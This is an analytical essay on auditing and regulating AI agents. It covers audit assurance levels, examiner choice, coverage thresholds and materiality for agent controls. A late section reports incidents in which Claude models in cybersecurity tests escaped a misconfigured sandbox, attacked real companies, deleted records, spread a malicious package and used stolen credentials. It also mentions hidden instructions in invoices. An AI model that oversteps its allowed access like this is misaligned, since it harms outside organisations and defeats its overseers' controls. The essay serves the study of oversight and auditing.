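The paper judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible in January 2026, for technical and organisational reasons. AAL-3 requires an auditor to rule out large training runs that the company has not disclosed. Doing so depends on compute accounting, which means tracing all the company's computing power to known uses, much as an accountant traces cash. A developer's data centres can run an enormous number of calculations, and nobody yet has a dependable way to prove what each machine was doing. The auditor also needs to study the models' inner workings thoroughly and detect changes automatically, and researchers are still developing the tools for both.

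Giving auditors deep access is also a security risk, because a stolen copy of a model could be worth billions of dollars. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets an outsider run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. AAL-3 is also hard to organise, because it needs several accredited audit firms working for years, a body that can inspect their work, and money from someone other than the company under audit.

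AAL-4 is meant to hold up even if a well-funded company tries hard to cheat. It would need tamper-evident logs across all of a developer's systems, and hardware that can prove what it has run. The paper compares this standard to verifying an arms control treaty. It estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

Most deployers don't need an answer to the question that makes the top levels so hard. An examiner testing the manufacturer's $50,000 approval threshold has to show that the payment software refuses to release a larger payment without approval, and that nobody changed the setting during the year. The examiner can do this without knowing how the developer trained the model. An examiner can probably give reasonable assurance on a control like that, but may be able to give only limited assurance on a claim that the model ignores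 hidden instructions in invoices.

An agent control attestation could therefore give a separate level of assurance for each kind of claim. A single level low enough for the claim that is hardest to verify would understate the assurance available for the spending limit, while a higher level would give readers too much confidence in the model. Readers might notice only the highest of the separate levels, so the opinion would need to put the claim with the least assurance first.

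### Government examiners

Another option is to have government staff examine the controls. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs argued for the SAFE AI Act by saying that "no industry gets to police itself". A public examiner doesn't lose income by finding a company's controls inadequate, whereas a private auditor depends on its client for fees. Rice and Weber's findings suggest that such ties can affect what companies report.

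Government examiners can also act on what they find. A private auditor who discovers that a developer's test environment leaks can give an adverse opinion, but must rely on customers or investors to respond. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block the model's release. That power is most valuable when the harm would be irreversible and would fall on people who have no dealings with the developer. Government examiners may also have information that a private firm cannot get, such as classified intelligence about how foreign hackers use AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that AAL-4 would probably need government involvement for this reason.

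A voluntary White House scheme already provides a limited version of government examination, giving the government up to 30 days to review frontier models before release. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues describe the scheme in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* and warn that businesses waiting for a new model could face delays.

The main objection is that governments may not have enough people who can do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly to avoid depending entirely on governments' technical expertise, capacity and speed. Pay makes it harder for governments to hire, since most US federal salaries stop at a little under $200,000 and a leading AI company can offer an experienced researcher several times as much. Congress could relax the limit, as it has for bank regulators, which set their own pay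 scales. Private audit firms would also have to compete with AI companies for staff, but they could raise their fees to fund higher salaries.

Silicon Valley Bank had both a private auditor, KPMG, and public examiners from the Federal Reserve, so it is a useful test of the case for public examiners. The Fed's examiners recognised governance problems that KPMG's opinion did not cover, but they did not force the bank to fix them in time. Their ratings were confidential, so depositors could read only KPMG's opinion. Public examination would protect people better if the examiner had to act, or publish its findings, within a fixed time after finding a serious weakness.

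In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding safety standards set by government and for mandatory, independent audits, which the government would not necessarily conduct itself. Government standards would address the main flaw in the Illinois audit, which is that auditors hold developers to promises the developers wrote themselves.

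The choice of examiner depends as much on the number of companies as on principle. Few developers train the most capable models, so 200 government evaluators could put more than thirty people in each of the six companies that signed the accord. There are far more deployers. If 5,000 of them each needed 600 hours of testing a year, as in the invented example of costs above, the work would take 3 million hours, or about 1,900 full-time examiners at 1,600 hours each. A government that hired them all would have few experts left for the developers, where its power to stop a release matters most. Private examiners are therefore more practical for deployers, provided that public inspectors repeat some of their tests.

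## Deciding which companies and which agents are covered

The number of examiners a regime needs depends on which companies have to comply. Congress and the SEC have decided which companies Section 404(b) covers mainly by size, and they have exempted more and more companies since 2010. Company size would be a poor test for AI agents, because a tiny company can run an agent that moves very large sums. Basing coverage on what an agent has permission to do would be better, although companies would find ways around that rule too.

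### Three exemptions since 2010

Section 404 applies only to companies that file regular reports with the SEC. According to the Federal Register, these are companies that list securities on an exchange, have sold them in a registered public offering, or have widely held shares. The original Act exempted investment funds but not small companies. The SEC kept postponing compliance for companies with less than $75 million of public float, and three exemptions from attestation followed.

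| Year | Who acted | Which companies | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Congress, in the Dodd-Frank Act | Those with less than $75 million of float | While they stay small |
| 2012 | Congress, in the JOBS Act | Emerging growth companies, which are newly listed and have revenue under a limit that is now $1.235 billion | Up to about five years |
| 2020 | SEC | Those with less than $100 million of revenue and less than $700 million of float | While they stay under both limits |

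Congress meant the 2012 exemption to give new companies time to adjust to public reporting. In 2020, the SEC argued that part of the cost of attestation is the same for every company, and that a company with little revenue may have to pay for it by hiring or investing less.

The $75 million threshold for the 2010 exemption comes from SEC rules, not the statute. Congress exempted every company that was neither an "accelerated" nor a "large accelerated" filer, and the SEC defines both categories. In 2011 the SEC's staff, at Congress's request, studied companies with $75 million to $250 million of float and recommended no change in who had to comply. In 2020 the SEC changed its definitions and exempted some companies in that range.

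### Staying under $75 million

A size threshold gives companies near it a reason to stay small. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies below $75 million held down their float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. A company can do this by lowering its share price or reducing the number of those shares. Suppose outsiders hold 10 million shares of an exempt company at $7.60 each, for a float of $76 million. If the company buys back 200,000 of them before the SEC's test date and the price doesn't change, its float drops to about $74.5 million and it stays exempt.

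In a 2008 draft of the study, Gao and colleagues examined companies with a market value of up to $150 million, using those already subject to the duty as a comparison group. The $75 million line no longer mattered much to that group, because under the rules of the time a company could leave it only if its revenue and float both stayed below $25 million for two years. The draft compared June 2003 to December 2005 with 1999 to 2001, before the Act. In a difference-in-differences estimate, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to be under $75 million a year later.

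| What exempt companies did | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| Invested less | Those with at least $45 million of float cut investment by 3.3 percent of total assets, relative to smaller exempt companies |
| Paid out more cash | The chance of a dividend or share buyback rose by 1.9 points, and by another 3.2 points at the larger ones (the average was 9.8 percent) |
| Left fewer shares with outsiders | About 4 percent fewer at the larger ones, relative to smaller exempt companies |
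| Published more bad news | Its share of good and bad press releases rose by 29 points in the quarter that ended on the test date |
| Reported lower earnings | The chance of a rise on the year before fell by 5.4 points in the same quarter |

The last two rows probably reflect the SEC's practice of measuring float on a single day each year. Earnings tended to rebound in the following quarter, as expected if managers had pushed them down temporarily. The figure for bad news is imprecise because it comes from only 175 company-quarters. The fall in investment is the most worrying result, because a company that gives up a good project to keep its float down loses the value the project would have created.

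Attestation may not explain all of this, because companies below the line also got more time to file their reports. The study also covers the years when AS 2 was in force and compliance cost the most. Its published version found no evidence that managers kept their companies small to protect private benefits. Many may instead have thought that compliance cost more than it was worth.

Regulators can look for companies that keep their float down to avoid a rule by counting the companies on each side of its threshold. Suppose about 100 companies would normally have a float of $70 million to $75 million, and about 95 would have a float of $75 million to $80 million. If the real counts are 120 and 75, around 20 companies have probably kept their float below $75 million to avoid the rule. *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation* applies this method, called bunching analysis, to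 Section 404(b). It reasons that a company will give up more to stay below the threshold if it expects compliance to cost more.

### The SEC's $2 billion proposal

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed to require attestation only from companies that have had at least $2 billion of public float for two years running and have reported to the SEC for at least 60 months. Under the current rules, a company can need attestation once it has $75 million of float and 12 months of reporting. The exempt companies would make up about 81 percent of reporting companies but only 6.5 percent of total float. About 1,600 companies, roughly 60 percent of those that now need attestation, would no longer need it.

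The SEC argues partly that a higher threshold would restore the share of companies its top category originally covered. When it created the category in 2005, the $700 million threshold covered about 18 percent of companies and nearly 95 percent of float. Share prices have since risen, and the same threshold now covers 35 percent of companies and 98.8 percent of float. A $2 billion threshold would cover about 19 percent of companies and 93.5 percent of float.

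The SEC also argues that compliance is a greater burden for smaller companies, and that lighter rules would lead more companies to go public and stay public. The number of companies filing on its domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024, though the SEC cites research that attributes the decline to other causes, such as easier access to private capital.

The two-year test is meant to stop companies from moving in and out of the duty as the stock market rises and falls. Each year's figure would use the average share price over ten trading days, which is harder to push down than a single day's price. But a company enters the top category only after two consecutive years above $2 billion, so one with a float of about $2.1 billion could stay exempt indefinitely by dipping below that threshold every other year.

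Georgiev supports simpler categories but objects that the proposal would exempt some very large companies. GE Vernova has a $144 billion float and about 75,000 employees, and its latest annual report includes an auditor's opinion on its controls. It would become exempt because it split from General Electric less than 60 months ago, even though its businesses had belonged to a public company for years. GE HealthCare, with a $34 billion float, would be exempt for the same reason. Georgiev asks the SEC to keep companies in the top category if they are already there, and to shorten the wait for large future spin-offs.

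Georgiev also objects to measuring coverage by share of total float. That measure suits an investor who holds the whole market, but the 93.5 percent figure doesn't reassure one with most of their savings in a single exempt company. Georgiev also questions whether Congress, by letting the SEC define the categories, authorized it to make such a large change. A law on AI agents would face a similar problem, since any technical threshold will need updating. Congress could let the regulator widen coverage by rule but set a minimum that only new legislation could reduce.

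The comment period closed on July 20, 2026, and the SEC had not adopted the proposal by the end of October. If it does so by year-end, the new rules could affect companies' reports as early as 2027, according to the law firm Maynard Nexsen's *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting* (2026).

### Companies that securities law would miss

Securities law would be a poor basis for requiring attestation of agent controls, because it doesn't cover most private companies. A privately funded developer could train one of the world's most capable models without having to report under Section 404. If it then listed its shares, the SEC's proposal would exempt it from an auditor's attestation for five years, whatever its size.

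A waiting period is easier to defend for accounts than for agents, since a newly public company needs time to build its finance department. An agent can do as much damage in a company's first month as in its sixth year, and perhaps more, because the staff have had less practice controlling it. If the manufacturer changed the model behind its payment agent three times a year, it would use fifteen models before an examiner arrived.

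Float is also the wrong measure of the harm at stake, since an agent may harm people who own no shares in the company. The SEC can exempt four-fifths of companies and still cover most of the float because a few companies account for nearly all of it. Nobody knows whether the potential for harm from agents is as concentrated.

### Four places to draw the line

A legislator could instead base coverage on overall company size, training compute, the number of agents, or what an agent has permission to do. No regulator has used any of these criteria for agent controls, so any account of how companies would get around them is inference.

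A test based on revenue or staff numbers would at least cover private companies. A large deployer could avoid it by putting its payment agent in a small subsidiary, but a regulator could respond by counting the revenue or staff of the whole corporate group. A regulator would find it harder to deal with a deployer that hired a small, independent contractor to run the agent. The agent would then handle the same money at a company with fewer people to watch it.

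Training compute is the number of calculations that go into making a model. Some AI laws already use it to pick out developers: the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold. Training one with 100 billion parameters on the same amount of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below it. Yet the smaller model may have much of the larger one's ability if the developer trains it on the larger one's outputs. The bigger difficulty is that most deployers don't train models. A compute threshold can identify developers whose models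 deserve scrutiny, but not deployers who have connected a model to a bank account.

Agents are hard to count because it is unclear what counts as one. Ten copies of a program that share a purpose and a set of credentials could be one agent or ten. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face numbered in the hundreds, yet a company might register such a group as a single system. A limit based on a count would also encourage deployers near it to merge agents, even when that weakens their controls. If the manufacturer combined the agent that enters payments with the one that checks them, it would have fewer agents but lose a useful separation of duties.

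A permission test asks what an agent could do before a person had to agree. It might cover any company whose agents can release more than $1 million a day, delete data that the company cannot restore, or change security settings. Companies could try to avoid this as well:

- A deployer could split a $3 million daily limit among four agents with $750,000 each. The regulator would need to add up the limits of all the agents a company controls, including those that contractors run for it.
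- It could lower the limits on the day of the test and raise them again afterwards, much as companies near $75 million released bad news before their test date. A company sets permissions deliberately, so there is no market noise to average out, and the regulator could use the highest limit in force at any time in the year.
- As in the earlier example, it could have a clerk release payments without reading them. The regulator would have to count those payments as the agent's own unless the clerk had the time and information to refuse them.

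A test based on permissions still has an advantage over the other three. The companies that Gao and colleagues studied stayed exempt by forgoing investment, which did not make their accounts more reliable. By contrast, a deployer that stayed exempt by lowering its agents' payment limit and keeping it low would have reduced the risk.

### A payroll firm with one agent

A hypothetical payroll firm has twelve employees, $3 million in annual revenue and no outside shareholders. It rents access to a model and runs one agent, which collects wages from client companies and sends them to the clients' workers. The agent can release $40 million on a busy payday. The first threshold below is the SEC's proposal, and the others are examples.

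| Threshold | The payroll firm | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion of public float | No public shares | No |
| $100 million of revenue | $3 million | No |
| 10²⁵ training operations | Has trained no model | No |
| 50 agents | One | No |
| Agents can release $1 million a day without a person's approval | $40 million | Yes |

The firm's small size makes the danger worse. If a hidden instruction sent one payday's wages to a thief, the loss would equal more than thirteen years of the firm's revenue, so the firm could not repay it. Small companies may also be slower to repair their controls. Among the companies that now fall below the SEC's accelerated category, about a quarter reported ineffective financial controls for four years in a row up to 2024, compared with about 4 percent of accelerated filers. Those companies may lack the staff to repair their controls, as the payroll firm would.

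Giving this firm the same examination as a large deployer would make little sense. One round of tests on the thirty controls in the earlier example would cost $240,000, or 8 percent of the firm's revenue. An examiner could instead test only the five controls that protect the clients' money from the agent. At twenty hours each and $400 an hour, that would cost $40,000. If one of the five depended on the model and the firm used four models in the year, that control would need three more tests, raising the total to $64,000, or about 2 percent of revenue.

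The firm might still find that too burdensome. It could have an employee compare each client's payment list with figures the client had sent separately, and have the bank hold the wages until that employee approved them. If the employee really made the comparison, the agent could no longer release the money alone, and the firm would rightly fall below the threshold.

### The AI tool at Binance

A test based only on payments would be too narrow. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. By the company's account, they first used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the AI tools helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked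 on Binance's wallets, the systems that control its cryptocurrency. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed North Korean hackers (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

The company that installs such a tool decides which internal systems it can reach, no matter who trained the underlying model. An examiner could test the developer's model thoroughly without learning anything about Binance's network, so a duty that covered only developers would have left this part of the attack unexamined.

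These accounts say the AI tools helped the hackers reach engineers' devices, but don't describe the tools sending cryptocurrency. If the tools couldn't send it, a $1 million payment threshold would not have covered them. The permission test should therefore also cover agents that could cause a payment indirectly, such as one that can install software on the computer of someone who approves transfers. Even if the tools had been covered, an examination might not have prevented the theft, because the hackers had other ways in.

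Developers need to be covered too, partly because they run agents themselves, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face case. A law could cover any company that met either of two tests, one based on training compute for developers and the other based on permissions for anyone who runs an agent.

The regulator would need to make some effort to find the deployers. The SEC knows which companies must comply because they already file reports with it, but a private company can widen an agent's permissions without telling anyone. Banks could ask business customers whether software will release payments without a person's approval, and report those above the threshold. Companies would also have to declare agents that act only inside their own systems, since banks would miss these. A year of declarations before the first examinations would show the regulator how many deployers each possible threshold would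 cover.

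## Writing the control criteria and defining a material weakness for agents

Once a law defines which agents it covers, examiners need written criteria for judging the controls on them. Financial auditors have such criteria, and they use money to measure how serious a failure is. The criteria would transfer to agents better than the monetary measure, because an agent can do serious harm that is hard to price.

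### Why an opinion needs criteria

Suppose two examiners visit the manufacturer and find that a manager approves every payment above $50,000 but spends about ten seconds on each. One calls the control effective because every payment was approved, and the other calls it ineffective because nobody can check an invoice in ten seconds. Without agreed criteria, neither is wrong, and the company could hire whichever examiner it preferred.

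The SEC dealt with this in its 2003 rules by setting conditions for any framework that management uses. The framework must be free from bias, relevant to financial reporting, and complete enough to include anything that would change the conclusion. It must also allow "reasonably consistent" measurements of a company's controls. COSO's framework met these conditions, but the SEC did not require companies to use it and named Canadian and British frameworks that were also suitable. The auditor uses the same framework as management, so they measure the same thing even if they disagree about the facts.

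The SEC's proposed rules included no test for when managers could call their controls effective. Several commenters asked for one, and the final rules bar managers from calling their controls effective if there is even one material weakness. Whether they can do so therefore depends heavily on how "material" is defined.

### Five percent of profit

A fact is material if a reasonable person would probably consider it important. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that an error below 5 percent of profit, commonly measured before tax, is not material. If the manufacturer earns $200 million before tax, its threshold is $10 million.

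The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts 5 percent as a first step but not as a complete test. In the bulletin's example, a company and its auditor find errors that overstate net income by 4 percent and conclude that the errors don't matter. The SEC's staff wrote that relying on a percentage alone has "no basis in the accounting literature or the law". A small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, triggers a bonus for managers or conceals an illegal transaction. For example, if analysts expect the manufacturer to earn $200 million and it earns $197 million, an error that adds $3 million to reported profit is only 1.5 percent of profit but hides the failure to meet the forecast.

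These exceptions make the test fairer but less consistent. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, refused to set a general formula, even though it knew of a study in which auditors' judgements of materiality varied. Managers can also argue that an error above 5 percent is immaterial because profits were unusually low that year. At Macy's, the same hidden costs were about 3 percent of one year's profit and more than all of another year's. Still, financial auditors who disagree usually start from the same number and can argue about why a particular case is different, whereas examiners of agents have no such number.

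The SEC's bulletin also does not address whether an event matters to investors for non-financial reasons, so it gives no guidance on an agent that breaks into another company's systems without costing the agent's owner money.

### Agents that already fall under Section 404

Auditors can already examine some agents' controls under existing law. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), from Uniqus, a consultancy that sells advice on the subject, describes agents that read invoices, prepare accruals and match incoming cash to customers' bills. Agents in purchasing, sales or payroll can also affect the accounts. Section 404 covers controls over financial reporting whether people or software carry them out, so a public company already has to assess these agents.

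COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) keeps the existing framework, with its five components, and sorts uses of generative AI into eight types by what the system does. One type is agents that carry out tasks with several steps. For them, COSO recommends testing changes to the agent's instructions before they go live and requiring more than one person to approve those changes. It also recommends checking afterwards whether the agent followed company policy.

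COSO's most useful idea is to treat a model's output as a claim that needs evidence. From this it derives a test of "reliance", which determines how much evidence a control needs. Suppose an agent matches the manufacturer's invoices to its purchase orders. If a manager approves payments by looking only at the agent's matches, the company relies on the agent and must keep a record of the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose any sample, and show how staff resolved exceptions. If the manager repeats the matching on all or some of the invoices and records the work, the company doesn't rely on the agent and may need less evidence.

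The distinction is clear enough for two auditors to apply consistently, but a company could exploit it. A manager might redo twenty easy invoice matches each month and leave the agent's difficult ones unchecked. The auditor would have to check whether the sample included the invoices the agent was most likely to get wrong.

COSO also suggests that the definition of a "control failure" may need to change, because generative AI can give different results each time. A system might have to stay within set tolerances for accuracy, data leaks, bias and other qualities, rather than simply pass or fail. Tolerances make sense for reading invoices, since no person or model reads every one correctly, but the company would choose them. With a 1 percent tolerance, the agent in the earlier example, which sends 0.5 percent of 200,000 payments to the wrong account, would not count as a control failure despite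 making 1,000 wrong payments.

A tolerance also makes little sense for a hard limit. If a payment of $60,000 is over the limit, payment software that rejected only 99 percent of such payments would be broken. Criteria for agents should therefore set tolerances only for what the model does, and use pass or fail for limits that ordinary software enforces.

### The assumptions behind the signatures

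A more basic objection is that agents break assumptions behind Section 404 and Section 302, under which executives certify their company's reports. In a paper, Alex Li argues that both sections assume that people design, operate and monitor the controls, that someone can identify the person who operated a control and hold them accountable, and that controls work in a predictable way that others can observe and reproduce. Li finds six gaps where agents violate these assumptions. On this view, certification is weaker because a chief executive cannot meaningfully evaluate a process whose reasoning is neither visible nor repeatable. The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights reported a similar concern from the advisory firm WTW in March 2026. It added that many teams configure an agent that proposes accounting entries in the same way as a tool that summarises papers for the board, though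 only the entries go into the company's records.

The assumption about human operators seems weaker than Li suggests. Companies have used automated controls for decades, such as payment software that holds back transfers above a limit without a human operator. An auditor identifies who set the limit and who can change it. Accountability can work the same way for an agent if the company names an owner for it, as COSO recommends.

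The point about reproducing a control is stronger. An auditor who repeats a bank reconciliation should get the same answer as the clerk, but one who gives an agent the same invoice again may get a different answer, especially if the developer has updated the model. Human judgement isn't perfectly repeatable either, and a manager who approves a payment in March might have refused it in June, so an auditor needs enough of a record to work out what happened and whether it was acceptable.

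Li's later version of the paper replaces the assumption that controls are predictable with a test of whether an auditor can reconstruct the evidence. It applies only to some categories of agent and concludes that certification "may be attenuated". This narrower claim is more convincing, and it suggests a rule that a designer could use: if an agent's decision matters to the accounts and nobody can reconstruct it, the missing record should itself count as a deficiency.

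### Could two examiners agree?

The SEC's demand for consistent measurement suggests testing any proposed criteria by asking whether two competent examiners would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

The best-known general standards would probably be inadequate as control criteria for agents. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its use of AI. Certification bodies audit companies against it, but a certificate shows mainly that a company has a process for setting objectives and managing risks, not that a payment agent's limit works. *AI Governance Verified* (2026), an unfinished technical proposal, overstates the problem slightly when it objects that the standard produces nothing an outsider can verify. It also objects that NIST, the US standards agency, offers no certification or attestation for its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary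 guide to identifying and handling AI risks. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept, so two examiners could agree on every fact and still have no common standard for what counts as a failure.

Advice written for agents is more specific. KPMG recommends keeping a central inventory that records each agent's owner and risk rating, and limiting each agent's access to what it needs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the tests should run without internet access, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. The model's instructions should state which systems it may access, and a monitor should end any test that goes beyond those systems.

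| Criteria | Examiners would probably agree on | They could disagree on |
|---|---|---|
| COSO's 2026 guidance | Whether the company recorded the model version and who approved changes | Whether its accuracy threshold is strict enough |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether it has a policy and a risk assessment | Whether a particular limit on an agent is adequate |
| NIST framework | Whether it has considered a given risk | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
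| KPMG's advice | Whether each listed agent has an owner | How much access an agent really needs |
| Anthropic's practices | Whether someone checked for internet access before a test | Whether testers spent long enough trying to break out |

A regulator could measure agreement before adopting any criteria. It could give two examiners the same 100 case files and ask whether each set of controls was effective. Raw agreement would be misleading if most controls were good, because two examiners who guessed "effective" most of the time would often match. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

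kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose the examiners agree on 86 files and each rates 80 of the 100 effective. By chance they would agree on 68 percent of the files (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.56, so they achieved a little more than half the possible improvement over chance. The regulator could rewrite whichever criteria caused the 14 disagreements and repeat the test.

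Whether examiners agree that a company has met a criterion often depends on how the criterion is worded. They could easily disagree about "The company keeps appropriate limits on agent payments." A better criterion would require that the payment software reject every payment above the agent's limit, and that two named people who don't run the agent approve any change to that limit. It would also require the company to attempt a test payment above the limit every morning and suspend the agent if the payment goes through. Two examiners could hardly disagree about whether a company had done these things.

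Agreement among examiners isn't enough, though. They would agree on whether a company had a written AI policy, but having one is weak evidence that the company's agents are under control. Exact criteria can also go out of date, and companies can meet them without reducing the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors be able to set their own metrics and criteria instead of checking the ones a company has chosen, and that the criteria be protected against gaming. But if every auditor sets different criteria, companies will look for a lenient auditor. It would be safer for a regulator to define what each control must achieve and what counts as failure, and let examiners choose how to test the controls.

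### A payment limit that fails for three days

The manufacturer's agent may pay up to $50,000 at a time and make up to 400 payments a day. One Monday a software update disables the check that enforces its limits, and nobody notices until Wednesday evening. If the agent had made every payment it was allowed to, it would have paid out:

$50,000 × 400 × 3 = $60 million

The manufacturer's materiality threshold is $10 million, and the exposure is six times that amount. The exposure could be even higher if nothing else enforced the $50,000 limit while the check was down, because a single payment could then have been as large as the account balance.

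Now suppose the agent made 1,200 correct payments in those three days, averaging $4,000 each, and no money was lost. Under the PCAOB's standard, the severity of the weakness depends on the error that was reasonably possible, even if none happened, so the $4.8 million total doesn't show that the weakness was trivial. The auditor also considers how easily someone could steal the asset, and cash is about as easy to steal as any asset. The auditor doesn't have to put a percentage on "reasonable possibility".

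The size of the possible error is harder to settle. The PCAOB directs auditors to consider the transactions exposed to the flaw, and notes that an overstatement usually can't exceed the recorded amount. The company could use this to defend its figure of $4.8 million. But auditors must also consider the volume expected in future, and a hijacked agent wouldn't keep to the usual amounts. Criteria for agents should define exposure as what the agent could have paid, not what it did pay, because otherwise two examiners could reach opposite conclusions from the same logs.

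The examiner then looks for compensating controls, which must be precise enough to stop a material loss. The table compares four cases, assuming the $50,000 limit and the daily count still hold unless a separate cap replaces them.

| What stops the agent | Most it could pay first | Compared with $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice after three days | $60 million | Above |
| Staff review all payments each evening | $20 million | Above |
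| An alert stops it within two hours of an eight-hour day | $5 million, if payments are evenly spread | Below |
| The bank separately caps it at $2 million a day for three days | $6 million | Below |

At $20 million a day, someone would have to stop the agent within half a working day to keep the loss under $10 million. Even the two-hour alert works only if the software limits payments per hour, because an agent could otherwise make all 400 payments in a few minutes. The bank's cap is the most dependable control because it holds no matter how fast the agent works or whether anyone is watching.

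Without such a cap, the manufacturer has a material weakness in its agent controls. The check failed and nobody noticed, so there were two flaws. Under the PCAOB's standard, flaws that affect the same account can together amount to a material weakness even if none would alone.

Under Section 404, a good bank reconciliation might keep the same failure from being a material weakness. But it couldn't recover the money, so it shouldn't count as a compensating control over the agent.

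An examiner should also add up an agent's errors without letting them cancel out, because underpaying one supplier by $1 million harms that supplier even if the agent overpaid another by the same amount. Chaudhry and Saxena (2026), in *Internal Controls Over Generative AI*, describe an illustrative case in which an agent used old exchange rates to post 2,300 entries between companies in one group over three days. It overstated one company's accounts by $12 million and understated another's by the same amount, so the group's combined accounts showed no error.

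### Test environments that were not isolated

Money fails more seriously as a unit of measurement when an agent harms outsiders without taking any money. Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In September, it reported a fourth, which its first search had missed.

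All four happened in exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. The model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computers. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted records |
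| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran within about an hour, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real |

The control to grade is the isolation of the test environment. Its design depended on the environment's settings being right, and they were wrong. The earliest incident was in January 2026, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July. In August, Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

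An examiner would look for compensating controls and find few. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its released models, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. It generally reviewed only a sample of test records, after the tests had run. The public software registry's own security systems removed the malicious package, but Anthropic can't count another organisation's control as its own. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

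Harm had already happened four times, so there was more than a reasonable possibility of harm. A tolerance based on error rates would have hidden this. The first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004 percent, an error rate that would meet almost any accuracy target.

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents within six weeks. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developer intends. In September it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had recklessly pursued the task. It also thought it had trusted the models' stated reasons too much. If the grade depended on a model's motives, an examiner using the July explanation might have been more lenient than one using the September explanation. A grade based on the control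 would be the same in both cases, because the isolation had failed under either explanation.

The models' behaviour still affects how likely an open connection is to cause harm. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The simulation may not predict behaviour on the real internet, but at either rate it would be unwise to assume that a model will stop by itself.

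Anthropic argues that the behaviour stayed within a narrow task, that no model tried to hide its actions, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Those are good reasons to limit the finding to test environments, but they don't make the isolation effective. An examiner should call the isolation failure a material weakness for the period before the repairs, even though nobody has shown a large financial loss.

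### Choosing a unit of harm

A designer could measure harm by financial loss, by severity or by whether anyone can undo it.

Loss is the easiest measure to add up and compare. If it includes what outsiders lose, it can cover some of the harm that Section 404 ignores. But it depends on guesswork when an agent takes data or access instead of money. Suppose twenty organisations had to investigate and repair their systems after incidents like Anthropic's. The loss would be $8 million at $400,000 each and $12 million at $600,000 each, so whether it exceeded a $10 million threshold would depend on the estimate used.

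A fixed sum makes more sense than a share of the company's profit as the threshold for harm to outsiders, because a supplier who loses $10 million is no better off if a rich company caused the loss. If the limit were 5 percent of profit, a company that earned $20 billion could expose outsiders to losses of almost $1 billion before its weakness became material. A company that made no profit would need some other base, such as revenue.

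A severity scale can include harm that can't be measured in money. For instance, a regulator could rank reading a public file without permission below entering a private database, and rank both below disabling a hospital's computers. But examiners may apply such a scale differently. When Anthropic rated the behaviour of three of its models from green to red, it called the ratings subjective. Examiners would apply a list of specific events more consistently. Two examiners who disagree about whether an intrusion was "serious" can probably agree on whether an agent entered another organisation's production systems without permission.

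Irreversibility matters because later detection can't help if nobody can undo the damage, but it is a poor measure of how large the damage is. A $40 refund to the wrong customer may be impossible to recover but hardly matters, while an agent that shuts down a factory for a week can do enormous damage that the company later repairs. Irreversibility also depends on the victim as well as the agent. Deleting records may be a disaster for an organisation without backups but is only a nuisance for one that can restore them.

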